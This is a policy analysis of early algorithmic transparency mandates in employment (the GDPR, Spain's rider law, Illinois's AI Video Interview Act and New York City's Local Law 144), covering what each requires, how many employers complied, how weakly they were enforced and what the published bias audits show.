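# Did early algorithmic audit and disclosure mandates change anything?

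## What the four mandates require and how they were meant to work

A transparency duty is a legal obligation to tell the public, a regulator, workers' representatives or an affected person something about an algorithm or its results. Employers use algorithms to rank job applicants, allot shifts and rate performance, and applicants and workers rarely know which facts about them counted or how much. Four laws that took effect between 2018 and 2023 gave outsiders a right to some of this information.

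The earliest and broadest mandate is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It lets people ask an organisation for the data it holds on them and for an explanation of the logic behind certain automated decisions. The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act took effect in January 2020 and requires employers to tell applicants when software analyses their recorded interviews. Spain's "rider law" of 2021 gave works councils, which employees elect to represent them, a right to information about algorithms that affect working conditions. New York City's Local Law 144, whose final rules took effect in July 2023, requires employers to commission a yearly audit of certain hiring software and publish the results by sex and race.

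The GDPR requires disclosure to the individual, Illinois to the job applicant (and later a state department), Spain to the works council, and New York to the public online. Who receives the information and who decides whether the law applies both affect what each law could achieve.

### The GDPR: an answer on request

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

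Article 15 lets anyone ask whether an organisation holds personal data about them, and obtain a copy. For decisions that Article 22 covers, paragraph 1(h) also requires the organisation to disclose that automated decision-making exists and to supply "meaningful information about the logic involved", together with the significance and expected consequences for the person. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to provide the same information without being asked, which they usually do in a privacy notice.

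Article 12 requires the reply to be concise, intelligible, in plain language and normally free of charge. The organisation must reply within a month, or within three months if the requests are complex or numerous, but it may refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive. The penalties are by far the heaviest of the four laws. Data protection authorities can fine organisations that breach these rights up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

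Whether paragraph 1(h) applies depends largely on the meaning of "solely". In *Algorithmic information in the workplace*, a guide for Spain's labour ministry, Galdon Clavell, Ginès i Fabrellas and colleagues (2022) argue that a person who merely repeats the algorithm's verdict does not count as human involvement. If software picks the ten best candidates for a job and discards the rest, they say, the discarded candidates have undergone an automated decision, even if people then interview the ten. This reading favours applicants, but an applicant cannot easily find out which kind of process they went through, and the organisation initially decides whether paragraph 1(h) applies. The meaning of "meaningful information" was also unsettled. The EU's Court of Justice first defined the term in February 2025, according to *La regulación laboral de la gestión algorítmica* (2025), a guide by CCOO,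 one of Spain's two largest trade unions.

### Spain: information for the works council

The GDPR gives rights to individuals. *Spain*, a case study of the country's rider law by the EU's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), notes that the lack of any collective right makes these individual rights very hard to use in practice. Spain's lawmakers addressed part of that problem in the rider law, although the law began as a response to a different one.

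The original dispute was over whether couriers who work through delivery apps are employees. Spain's Supreme Court ruled in September 2020 that a courier for the platform Glovo was one. The government, the unions CCOO and UGT, and two employers' federations then negotiated a text and reached agreement on 10 March 2021. The government enacted it by decree in May, it took effect in August, and parliament passed it as an ordinary law in September. The official text, in BOE's *Ley 12/2021, de 28 de septiembre* (2021), makes two separate changes to the Workers' Statute, the country's main labour law:

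- A new paragraph, Article 64.4(d), gives the works council a right to know the "parameters, rules, and instructions" behind algorithms or AI systems that affect decisions with a bearing on working conditions, on getting a job or on keeping it.
- A new additional provision presumes that couriers are employees when a company manages their work by algorithm through a digital platform.

The law's popular name comes from the second change, and this has caused confusion about the first. EU-OSHA describes the algorithm clause as a duty on "every type of platform". Galdon Clavell and colleagues hold that it binds every employer that uses algorithms to manage staff and whose workers have collective representation. The statute supports the second reading. Paragraph (d) does not mention platforms, whereas the courier presumption expressly applies only to them, and the preamble lists the two aims separately.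 Eurofound's *Royal Decree-Law 9/2021, of 11 May* (2023), an entry in its database of labour law, shows no company-size threshold.

Opponents of the decree read it the same way. Fifty-two Vox deputies asked the constitutional court to strike it down. The Tribunal Constitucional's *Sentencia 147/2023, de 6 de noviembre de 2023* (2023) records their complaint that the government had slipped a general duty on any company into a law about one sector. The court dismissed the challenge. It justified the clause by the precarious position of couriers but did not limit it to them, and the four dissenting judges objected to the use of an emergency decree. The clause therefore binds companies in general, but in practice it depends on workers having representatives. This limits it most in platform work itself, where staff are dispersed and turnover is high.

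Galdon Clavell and colleagues use a simplified delivery algorithm to illustrate what a company must hand over. The software first excludes every courier more than a kilometre from the restaurant. It scores the rest, half on distance and half on how many peak hours they worked in the past two weeks, then offers the order to the courier with the highest score, and to the next in line if that courier declines. In their view, the company should tell the works council the two variables, their weights and the order of the steps. It should also describe, in terms a layperson can follow, the training data, the part humans play in the decision and any effects on equality between men and women. It need not disclose the source code.

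The clause reaches further than the GDPR in one important respect, because it covers algorithms that merely "affect" a decision, including a score that a manager consults and sometimes ignores. How much a company must disclose is in dispute. A representative of Adigital, an association of internet companies, told EU-OSHA that an algorithm has thousands of parameters and that isolating the relevant ones might be difficult. Lawmakers wrote in the preamble that the required disclosure leaves trade secrets intact. Lawyers for CCOO argue that a company may not decide on its own to withhold information as a trade secret, and must first put the matter to an impartial authority.

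The statute is also loose about timing. It entitles the council to information at whatever interval suits the case, in the wording that *Derecho de información algorítmica de los representantes de los trabajadores* (2024) quotes. The ministry's guide recommends telling the council before the company first uses the algorithm and before every change to it. A company that tells its council nothing commits a serious infringement, for which the Labour Inspectorate can fine it between €750 and €7,500, according to Kliemt.blog (2021), an employment-law blog. The council generally has no right to negotiate over the algorithm or veto it. The unions had asked for a registry of algorithms, but the final text omitted it, so no one outside the company sees what the council sees.

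### Illinois: notice first, numbers later

Illinois state representative Jaime Andrade learned in a graduate data analytics class that facial expressions could inform automated hiring decisions. He concluded that "people should have a right to know this is happening," according to TechTarget's *A backlash emerges over automated interviewing*, and sponsored the bill that became the Video Interview Act.

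The 2020 provisions of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act* (Illinois Compiled Statutes, 2023) set out what an employer owes applicants if it asks them to record video interviews for jobs based in Illinois and uses AI to analyse the recordings. Before the interview, the employer must notify the applicant that AI may analyse the video, explain how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it uses, and obtain consent. The employer may share the video only with people whose expertise or technology it needs to assess the applicant. If the applicant asks, the employer must delete the video within 30 days and instruct everyone else who holds a copy to do the same.

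Andrade's original bill would have required automatic deletion within 30 days after the hiring process ended. The state Senate changed this at the request of the Illinois Chamber of Commerce, whose lobbyist said employers wanted to use the interviews to improve the software.

Two objections from the time concern whether the Act could have worked even with full compliance. Mary Flowers, a fellow Democrat from Chicago, voted against it because she thought it would license a discriminatory practice and give employers "a way out". Ifeoma Ajunwa, a scholar of labour relations then at Cornell University, supported the notice and consent duties but warned that consent means less when the person asking for it controls the job. The Act's text partly supports her concern, because it bars employers from running the analysis on applicants who refuse but does not require them to consider those applicants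 another way.

Since 1 January 2022, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 102-0047* has required employers to collect the race and ethnicity of applicants who do and do not get an in-person interview after the AI analysis, and of those they hire. Employers must report these figures to the Illinois Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity (DCEO) by 31 December each year. DCEO must then tell the governor and the legislature by the following 1 July whether the data show racial bias in the use of AI. The act does not require employers to collect data on sex or to publish anything.

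This second duty binds only an employer that relies "solely" on the AI analysis to decide who gets an in-person interview. On a plain reading, a company whose recruiter also weighs the CV before deciding does not have to report. The 2020 duties apply to any AI analysis of the videos. Neither part of the Act sets a penalty, names an enforcement agency or defines artificial intelligence.

### New York City: a public audit

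Local Law 144 is the most detailed of the four. Council members introduced it in February 2020, and it became law in December 2021. AGORA's *NYC Local Law 144* (2021) is an unofficial copy of the full text. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, published two drafts of the detailed rules and postponed the start twice. The final rules took effect on 5 July 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023).

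The law covers an "automated employment decision tool" (AEDT). This is a computational process, derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, that produces a simplified output such as a score, a classification or a recommendation, and that substantially assists or replaces human discretion in hiring or promotion. In DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) a tool meets the "substantially assist or replace" condition only if the employer does one of three things:

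1. It relies solely on the output and considers no other factor.
2. It uses the output as one criterion among several and gives it more weight than any other.
3. It uses the output to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgement.

Whether a tool counts as an AEDT depends on how the employer uses it as well as on the software. Suppose two companies rent the same CV-scoring program. One gives the score more weight than anything else, while the other gives it exactly the same weight as the recruiter's impression. Only the first is using an AEDT. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, starts from the fact that employers judge for themselves whether the law covers them, and there is no formal procedure for challenging their judgement.

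A covered employer may use the tool only if an independent auditor has carried out a bias audit of it within the past year. The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The audit normally uses historical data from real applicants. This data may be pooled from several employers, and an employer can rely on such an audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, a term the rule does not define, the auditor may use test data but must explain where the data came from.

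The employer then has to publish a summary, or a link to one, on the employment section of its website before using the tool. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the number whose sex or race is unknown, and the resulting rates and ratios.

Employers must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that they will use an AEDT and tell them which qualifications and characteristics it assesses. A general statement on the careers page satisfies this requirement. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but DCWP added that the rules don't require employers to provide one.

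Enforcement depends on complaints. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, but notes that the statute is unclear about whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job posting.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. It allows an employer whose audit shows a large gap between groups to publish the result and keep using the tool. It does not require the employer to repair or replace the tool, or to explain the gap. Other laws against discrimination still apply, so employers have reason to be cautious about publishing. The audit may supply evidence for a complaint to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which would not ordinarily see such figures.

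### Selection rates, impact ratios and the four-fifths rule

The arithmetic in a bias audit is simple. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ highest selection rate of any group

If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. The men's is 1 by definition. If a tool produces scores without selecting anyone, as many do, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants. Auditors must calculate impact ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Asian women.

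The four-fifths rule is a US rule of thumb that treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The women in the example have a ratio of exactly 0.8; if 39 of them had advanced, it would have been 0.78. A low ratio does not prove discrimination, since the groups may differ in relevant qualifications, and a ratio above 0.8 does not rule it out. Local Law 144 does not use the threshold. DCWP's example of a hypothetical tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" includes ratios of 0.58 for white applicants and 0.33 for Asian women, but no instruction to act on them.

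When a group is small, one applicant can change its ratio a lot. In another of DCWP's examples, 7 of 17 Native American women advance, for a ratio of 0.789. If one more had advanced, the ratio would have been about 0.90. The rules let an auditor omit the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does, if the summary still gives the group's number of applicants, its selection rate and the reason for the omission.

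Scoring rates have a different weakness, because two groups can have equal shares above the median while one of them fills most of the top tenth. An employer that interviews only the top tenth would then publish a perfect ratio even though most of its interviewees came from one group.

### From duty to outcome

A disclosure leaves the decision itself where it was. For it to improve how people fare, a series of things has to happen:

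1. **The law applies.** The organisation's use of an algorithm falls within the legal definition.
2. **The organisation complies.** It publishes, reports or answers as the law requires.
3. **The information is usable.** The recipient can find it and understand it, and it bears on a decision they face.
4. **Someone uses it.** An applicant looks elsewhere, a works council raises the matter in talks, or a regulator opens a case.
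5. **The organisation changes.** It alters the tool, drops it, or changes how its staff rely on it.
6. **People are treated better** than they would have been without the law.

The laws depend on different people at the fourth step. The theory behind New York's law, according to *Null Compliance*, is that informed job seekers can avoid employers with discriminatory tools, which gives employers and vendors a reason to choose fairer ones. That seems hard for someone who needs a job. Spain's lawmakers relied on a body that already meets management and can bring in the Labour Inspectorate. The GDPR depends on individuals who are willing to write, wait and perhaps sue. The Illinois reporting duty relies on officials and legislators rather than the public.

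The fifth step can happen without the third or fourth, because an employer that expects an embarrassing audit may fix the tool before anyone outside sees the results. A change is also not always an improvement. If a company abandons an audited tool and goes back to having recruiters read CVs, it no longer has to publish anything, and applicants may be better or worse off. Nobody can tell which from the disclosure alone, because no law requires a bias audit of the recruiters.

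Researchers have studied different parts of this sequence with different methods.

| Kind of study | Steps it can observe | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance counts | 2, where a disclosure exists | Whether a missing disclosure breaks the law |
| Readings of published audits | 3, and the ratios employers report | Every employer that published nothing |
| Test requests under the GDPR | 2 and 3 | Whether the answers are complete and true |
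| Interviews and fieldwork | 1 to 5, through participants' accounts | How common the reported behaviour is |
| Court and company cases | 4 and 5, occasionally 6 | What happens where nobody sues or campaigns |
| Experiments and impact evaluations | 4, 5 or 6, usually one at a time | Whether the result holds in other settings |

The first two steps are hard to tell apart. A researcher who finds no audit on a New York employer's website cannot know whether the employer is breaking the law, has decided that its tool is not an AEDT, or uses no such tool. *Null Compliance* uses its title as the name for this uncertainty. Test requests avoid part of the problem. The GDPR requires an organisation to reply to a request for personal data, even if only to refuse it, so silence past the deadline is a breach that the sender can see. But under paragraph 1(h), an organisation can reply that it makes no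 solely automated decisions, and the sender usually cannot check.

The sixth step needs a comparison, because impact ratios that rise from one year's audit to the next could reflect a better tool, a different mix of applicants, or the worst performers dropping out of the published record. To attribute the rise to the law, a researcher would need outcomes for similar applicants at employers the law does not cover, or from before it took effect. None of the four mandates requires anyone to collect that data.

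## How many organisations complied

The most direct way to study a disclosure law is to count the disclosures. Outsiders can do this in New York and Illinois, whose laws require employers to publish their results or file them with the state. Disclosures under Spain's law and the GDPR are private, so researchers and regulators have had to study those laws by other means.

### The search for New York's audits

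*Null Compliance* contains the fullest count of employers' responses in New York. In October and November 2023, about four months after the law took effect, 155 Cornell University students looked for bias audits and notices from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

The researchers compiled a list of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates, the country's 100 top-ranked internship providers, and employers they already knew had published an audit. They removed companies far from New York, which left 511, and drew 391 of these at random. The sample therefore leans towards professional jobs and does not represent the city's whole economy. Employers of warehouse or restaurant staff may behave differently.

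Each student received an hour of training, then spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages as a job seeker might. The researchers told the students to save anything that might be relevant, and later discarded what did not qualify. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

| Employers | Number searched | Audit reports found | Notices found |
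|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The first row matters most because an employer that isn't hiring in the city has little reason to post a notice. Only 11 employers in the whole sample published both documents.

Including employers already known to have published an audit pushes these numbers up. In a pilot search one month after the law took effect, the researchers had found audit reports from 14 employers. If the random draw kept those employers in the same proportion as the rest, about 11 of them were in the final sample. Without them, the count would be roughly 7 audits at 380 employers, or 2%. This correction is rough, since some of the 14 probably belonged on the list anyway as recruiters of Cornell graduates. But Gerchick et al. (2025) found a similar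 figure without starting from Cornell's list. They gathered all the public audits they knew of as of early November 2024 and found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Not all of those companies necessarily hire in New York, but by then they had had 16 months to find an auditor.

The students found the search slow and frustrating. They clicked through an average of 19 pages looking for an audit and 17 looking for a notice, and often ran out of time. Employers had put the documents in page footers, careers FAQs, drop-down menus and downloadable PDFs. Many were mixed in with privacy notices, diversity statements and audits of other things, such as pay. Only 31% of the documents that students flagged as possible bias audits were genuine. Several apparent notices told applicants that the company did not use AEDTs, or did not rely solely on them, which does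 not exempt a company from the law. Only three of the genuine notices mentioned the types of data the tool used.

Professionals had trouble too. Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law* that the Cybersecurity Law Report, a trade publication, found only five companies' audit results in the law's early months, even with tips from lawyers and auditors. Consumer Reports, one of the study's partners, points out in its summary, *New Research*, that applicants may not know there is an audit to look for. An ordinary applicant would therefore probably do worse than either group.

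The researchers also emailed the employers twice to ask whether the search had missed anything. They sent 387 messages in the second round, and 26 employers completed the survey. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two of the remaining three supplied audits that the students had not found, so the students probably missed others among the employers that never replied. The number is hard to estimate because employers with an audit to show had more reason to answer.

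One company reported that it complies by not using AEDTs to hire for its New York jobs, though it uses them elsewhere. This is the clearest change of behaviour in the study, but the compliance count does not include it because a company without an AEDT has nothing to publish. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the law had led some New York employers to avoid the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing it. Neither source gives a basis for estimating how many employers did this.

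### Null compliance and the missing denominator

Null compliance means that a missing document is not necessarily a violation, so 14 audits at 267 employers do not establish a compliance rate of 5%. The researchers list seven possible reasons for a missing document, and the right-hand column below applies the law's requirements to each.

| Why a document might be missing | Is the employer breaking the law? |
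|---|---|
| It does not use an AEDT | No |
| It uses one but has not heard of the law | Yes |
| It has decided that its tool is out of scope | Only if it has judged wrongly |
| It accepts that the law applies but is still looking or waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private to limit its legal risk | Yes, if it is using the tool |
| It sends its notices by email or post | No, but this explains only a missing notice |
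| It has published the document somewhere hard to find | Possibly, since the audit summary must be conspicuous |

The study offers some evidence for several of these reasons. The 23 employers that said the law did not apply to them fall under the first or third, and the two audits that arrived by email fit the last. One employer from the early searches may also have withheld its audit report. It took the report down before the students began, and an archived copy shows impact ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories. The company did not answer the researchers, and it may simply have stopped using the tool in New York. Auditors interviewed for a companion study described clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

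The uncertainty matters because a compliance rate is the number of employers that published an audit divided by the number that should have, and only the first of these is visible:

compliance rate = 14 ÷ (267 × share of employers with a tool in scope)

| Share of the 267 employers with a tool in scope | Employers that should have published | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2% | 14 | 100% |
| 10% | 27 | 52% |
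| 25% | 67 | 21% |
| 50% | 134 | 10% |
| 100% | 267 | 5% |

The count does not show how many employers had a tool in scope, so it is equally consistent with two different compliance rates. If one employer in ten had such a tool, about half of them complied, which would be respectable for a new law with small fines and a four-month history. If half of the employers had one, about nine in ten of them ignored the law.

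The survey replies allow a rough guess at how many employers the law covered. Three of the 26 employers that replied, or about 12%, said that the law applied to them in some way. If the same share held among the 267 employers with New York jobs, 31 would be in scope and the compliance rate would be about 45%. This estimate is very weak because few employers replied, and those that did may differ from the rest. It also relies on each employer's own view of whether its tool is in scope, which an outsider would want to check. Industry surveys show that AI is common in recruitment, but much of that use may fall outside the law's definition, so they do not establish how many employers were covered either.

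The numerator is also somewhat uncertain, because some employers may publish audits that the law does not require, either out of caution or because an auditor sold them one. The students found an employer that had posted a bias audit beneath a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not an AEDT. If some of the 14 audits came from employers outside the law's scope, the true compliance rates are lower than those in the table.

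Repeating the search every year would not solve the problem. If a second group of students found ten audits where the first had found 14, employers might have started hiding bad results or stopped using their tools, and the count would not show which. The researchers therefore say they can report how many employers visibly complied but not how many broke the law.

### Illinois: three years without a filing

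Since 2022, Illinois's video-interview law has required certain employers to report the race and ethnicity of their applicants to the state's Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity. Richards (2023), the department's director, wrote to the governor and legislature that employers had reported no such data for the 12 months ending in November 2022. Richards (2024) gave the same result for the following year, as did the department's *2024 Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act Report* (2025) for the year ending in November 2024. The department issued the *2026 Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act Report* (2026) in June 2026, but the report's public catalogue entry describes the filing duty without giving a result.

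There may be no reports on file because no employer relied "solely" on the AI analysis and therefore none had to report, or because some employers had to report and did not.

The first explanation is plausible, because most companies can truthfully say that a recruiter also looks at the CV. An employer that relied on the software alone could exempt itself by adding a brief human check, which would cost less than collecting and filing the data. The law may therefore have changed how some employers hire without leading them to file anything, although no one has documented a case.

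There are also good reasons to suspect that some employers failed to report. Filing means giving state officials selection figures by race, and the law sets no penalty for failing to file. In a state as large as Illinois, at least one employer in three years probably let the software alone decide who was invited to an interview.

Another Illinois law requires large employers to obtain an equal pay certificate, whatever software they use. The state's labour department approved 3,175 submissions for these certificates in the 2024 fiscal year, denied 89 and revoked 12, according to the Commission on Government Forecasting and Accountability's *Abstracts of State Reports* (2025), a digest for legislators. So Illinois employers do send sensitive employment information to the state in large numbers when they know that a law covers them. This fits either explanation of the AI record, but it suggests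 that the empty file has more to do with the design of the video-interview law than with employers generally refusing to file.

DCEO's documents cannot settle the question, since they state only that the department received no data. They do not estimate how many employers use AI to analyse interviews, or mention any attempt to find out. The department could have told which employers were exempt and which ignored the duty if the law had required every employer using such software to file, even just to declare that a person also reviews the applicants. The provision has not produced the information that legislators wanted about racial bias in AI hiring. They do not seem to have treated it as urgent, since the commission that prepares the digest did not log the report for 2023 until 16 July 2025, more than a year after Richards had signed it.

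### How New York City enforced its law

A regulator is better placed than a student to resolve cases of null compliance, because it can ask employers how they use their software. But for the first two years of Local Law 144, DCWP mostly waited for complaints.

Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the City Council in June 2025 that it had passed the law in the last month of Mayor Bill de Blasio's administration, which gave DCWP no new resources to enforce it. She said the agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination and described the subject as "outside the scope of the agency". DCWP had therefore taken an "education-first approach", holding public roundtables and publishing guidance. She said there had not been many complaints.

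In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. Most of the detail below comes from two accounts of that review. DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers, published *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt wrote *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits. Both firms gain business if employers expect tougher enforcement, so their predictions deserve more caution than their reports of what the auditors found.

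The Comptroller concluded that enforcement had been "ineffective". DCWP had received only two complaints about AEDTs in the two years, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site. One reason may be that complaints were misrouted. The auditors posed as members of the public and called 311, the city's general hotline, to report problems with hiring tools. Operators misrouted 75% of these calls, DLA Piper reports, and the complaints never reached DCWP. In one case, the operator told the caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The auditors made 12 calls, of which three went to the right place, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT vendor. Twelve calls are too few to estimate the error rate precisely, but enough to show that the hotline was unreliable.

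Better routing would probably not have brought in many more complaints. To complain, an applicant has to know that an employer used an AEDT and failed to audit it, publish the results or give notice. An applicant who receives a standard rejection email knows none of this. Workers whose employer refuses them sick pay, by contrast, can see that something is wrong, so an agency can learn a good deal from their complaints. In 2025 DCWP received 2,494 complaints under its worker-protection programme, including 525 about paid time off and 734 from delivery workers, and secured $4.1 million in penalties, according to its *Worker Protection Metrics*. The tables have no line for Local Law 144, so they do not show whether DCWP opened any cases under it.

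The auditors also checked DCWP's only systematic review, which had examined 32 companies and found one problem. In the same companies, the auditors found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the companies' audits, the independence of the people who conducted them, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. No one had fully investigated these potential violations, and one company may account for several of them. Even so, differences of opinion can't explain a gap this large. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had staff with relevant expertise.

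Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP took the 32 companies it reviewed from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits. The review therefore covered employers that had made some effort to comply and left out those that had published nothing. The review's findings also weaken the compliance count. If audits from this group often had defects, some of the 14 New York employers in the students' tally had probably published documents that fell short of the law.

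Sources disagree on whether DCWP could have looked for violations on its own initiative. *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving the agency no proactive powers of investigation. The Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely used it. DCWP's reply supports the Comptroller's reading, because the agency attributed its reliance on complaints to a shortage of resources, not a lack of authority.

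In the same reply, DCWP said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It was unlikely to see any, because it had received only two complaints and had reviewed only employers with published audits. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to fix how it handles complaints, consult the technology office, check whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and software demonstrations in its investigations. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the auditors had identified. The changes it accepted should improve how it handles the cases that reach it, but they do little about employers that publish nothing and receive no complaints.

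### Signs of a change in 2026

Sam Levine became DCWP's commissioner in early 2026 under Mayor Zohran Mamdani, soon after the Comptroller's review. He had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division at the agency. The firm expects more aggressive enforcement, with algorithmic decision-making among the agency's priorities, and advises companies to inventory their automated employment decision tools. In a speech that autumn, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* in The Chief, a newspaper that covers the city's workforce.

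These are statements of intent, and the agency's best-known initiatives under Levine concern prices, fees and subscriptions. If DCWP did turn to hiring software, it could ask employers with no published audit which tools they use and how much weight recruiters give to the scores, which the students could not do. Even a modest random sample of these employers would give the first real estimate of how many employers the law covers.

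The New York City Council has not tightened the duties on employers. Its *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees and leaves the requirements of Local Law 144 unchanged. Hoodline reports that a separate bill would create an office to oversee AI, with an online complaint portal and the power to recommend enforcement to other agencies.

As of late 2026, no fine under Local Law 144 appeared in the accounts of the Comptroller's review or on DCWP's web page about the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. In August 2026 that page still carried a note that DCWP "will begin enforcement" on 5 July 2023.

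## What the published bias audits show

Few New York employers published a bias audit, but those audits contain the figures lawmakers wanted the public to see. The largest collection, in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), has 44 reports from July 2023 to early November 2024. A report can cover several tools or jobs, and these 44 contain 116 separate audits. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

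That figure is hard to interpret because the audits leave out many applicants, a few use invented data, and many may pool data from employers that use the same tool in different ways. A ratio above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that a tool treats groups alike, and a ratio below 0.8 may not describe the employer that posted it.

The six researchers, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, spent hundreds of hours finding the audits and copying their figures into a dataset they have published. They had to save their own copies because some employers and auditors replaced each old audit with the new one at the same web address. The collection covers so few large companies that it is a poor guide to employers in general. Three auditors, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting and BABL AI, produced 56% of the reports.

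### How often the ratios fall below 0.8

*Null Compliance* seems to contradict the 53% figure. It found reports from 18 employers, but some had posted the same document as their software vendor, which left 13 unique reports. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in these reports were below 0.8.

| | *Null Compliance* | Gerchick and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | October and November 2023 | July 2023 to November 2024 |
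| Published by | Employers | Employers and vendors |
| Material | 13 unique reports | 44 reports with 116 audits |
| Unit counted | Impact ratios | Audits |
| Result below 0.8 | 9 of 386 ratios (2.3%) | At least one ratio in 53% of audits |

Most of the difference probably comes from counting audits rather than individual ratios. A full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. A single low ratio puts the whole audit in the 53%. If 2.3% of all ratios were low and they fell at random across audits with 23 ratios each, about 42% of the audits would contain at least one. In practice low ratios cluster, because a tool that disadvantages Asian applicants will often disadvantage Asian women too, so the share would be somewhat smaller. The samples also differ, because Gerchick and colleagues had another year of audits to read and included those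 that vendors posted.

*Null Compliance* also contains a percentage that does not match its own count. Nine of the 386 ratios were below 0.8, so 97.7% were at or above it. The paper gives 96% and calls it a share of audit reports, but no whole number of reports out of 13 makes 96%. Employers had omitted about a fifth of the ratios because the groups were very small. If the 386 include those omissions, nine of the remaining 309 or so were below 0.8, which still leaves about 97.1% at or above it, so the raw count is safer to cite.

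That paper suggests that employers may mostly publish favourable audits, and there are some grounds for this. Auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of the four-fifths rule. A tool falls short if any one group's ratio is low, so the closest published figure is the 53%, not the nine low ratios in 386, and it roughly matches what the auditors described. Employers may still be withholding bad audits, and some auditors said their clients had done so, but the gap between the published record and the auditors' impressions is smaller than the nine low ratios suggest.

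Gerchick and colleagues also counted the results by sex, by race and by the two combined as separate sets. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 23% of these sets, but in none that compared only men and women. In 41% of the low sets, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of the rate for white applicants. The other 59% showed no clear pattern, since both the disadvantaged group and the comparison group varied. Chance probably explains part of this, because many of the groups are small.

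### Test data, odd comparisons and repeated results

Three-quarters of the reports used historical data from real applicants, and 16% used test data. The researchers could not identify the type of data in the remaining 9%.

The law sets no standard for test data. In one audit, the applicants' scores came from a random-number generator. Such scores have no connection to sex or race, so with enough of them every ratio will be close to 1, however the real tool behaves. In another audit, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group. Neither result helps an applicant who wants to know how the tool would treat them.

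Some of the arithmetic is also wrong, or at least unusual. Under the law's definition, an impact ratio cannot exceed 1, because the comparison group is the one with the highest rate. But 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1. Nearly all of these were DCI Consulting's audits for four employers (JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington) of tools made by HireVue, a large vendor of hiring assessments. Because of how DCI combined data, the comparison group sometimes did not have the highest rate.

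A tool can look less biased if the auditor doesn't use the group with the highest selection rate for comparison. Suppose that group's rate is 62.5%, but the auditor uses a group with a rate of 50%. A third group with a rate of 45% would have a ratio of 0.90, instead of 0.72 under the law's definition.

Together, these two findings imply that about 60 of the 116 audits came from four employers. The 53% figure therefore depends heavily on how those four and their auditor organised their reports, and a count by employer might be quite different. The audits are also not all independent. The researchers found "silent duplicates", reports from different employers with identical results for what seemed to be the same tool. They think the reports from these four employers include results from the same underlying analyses. Pooling would explain this and the law permits it, but the reports did not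 make the overlap clear.

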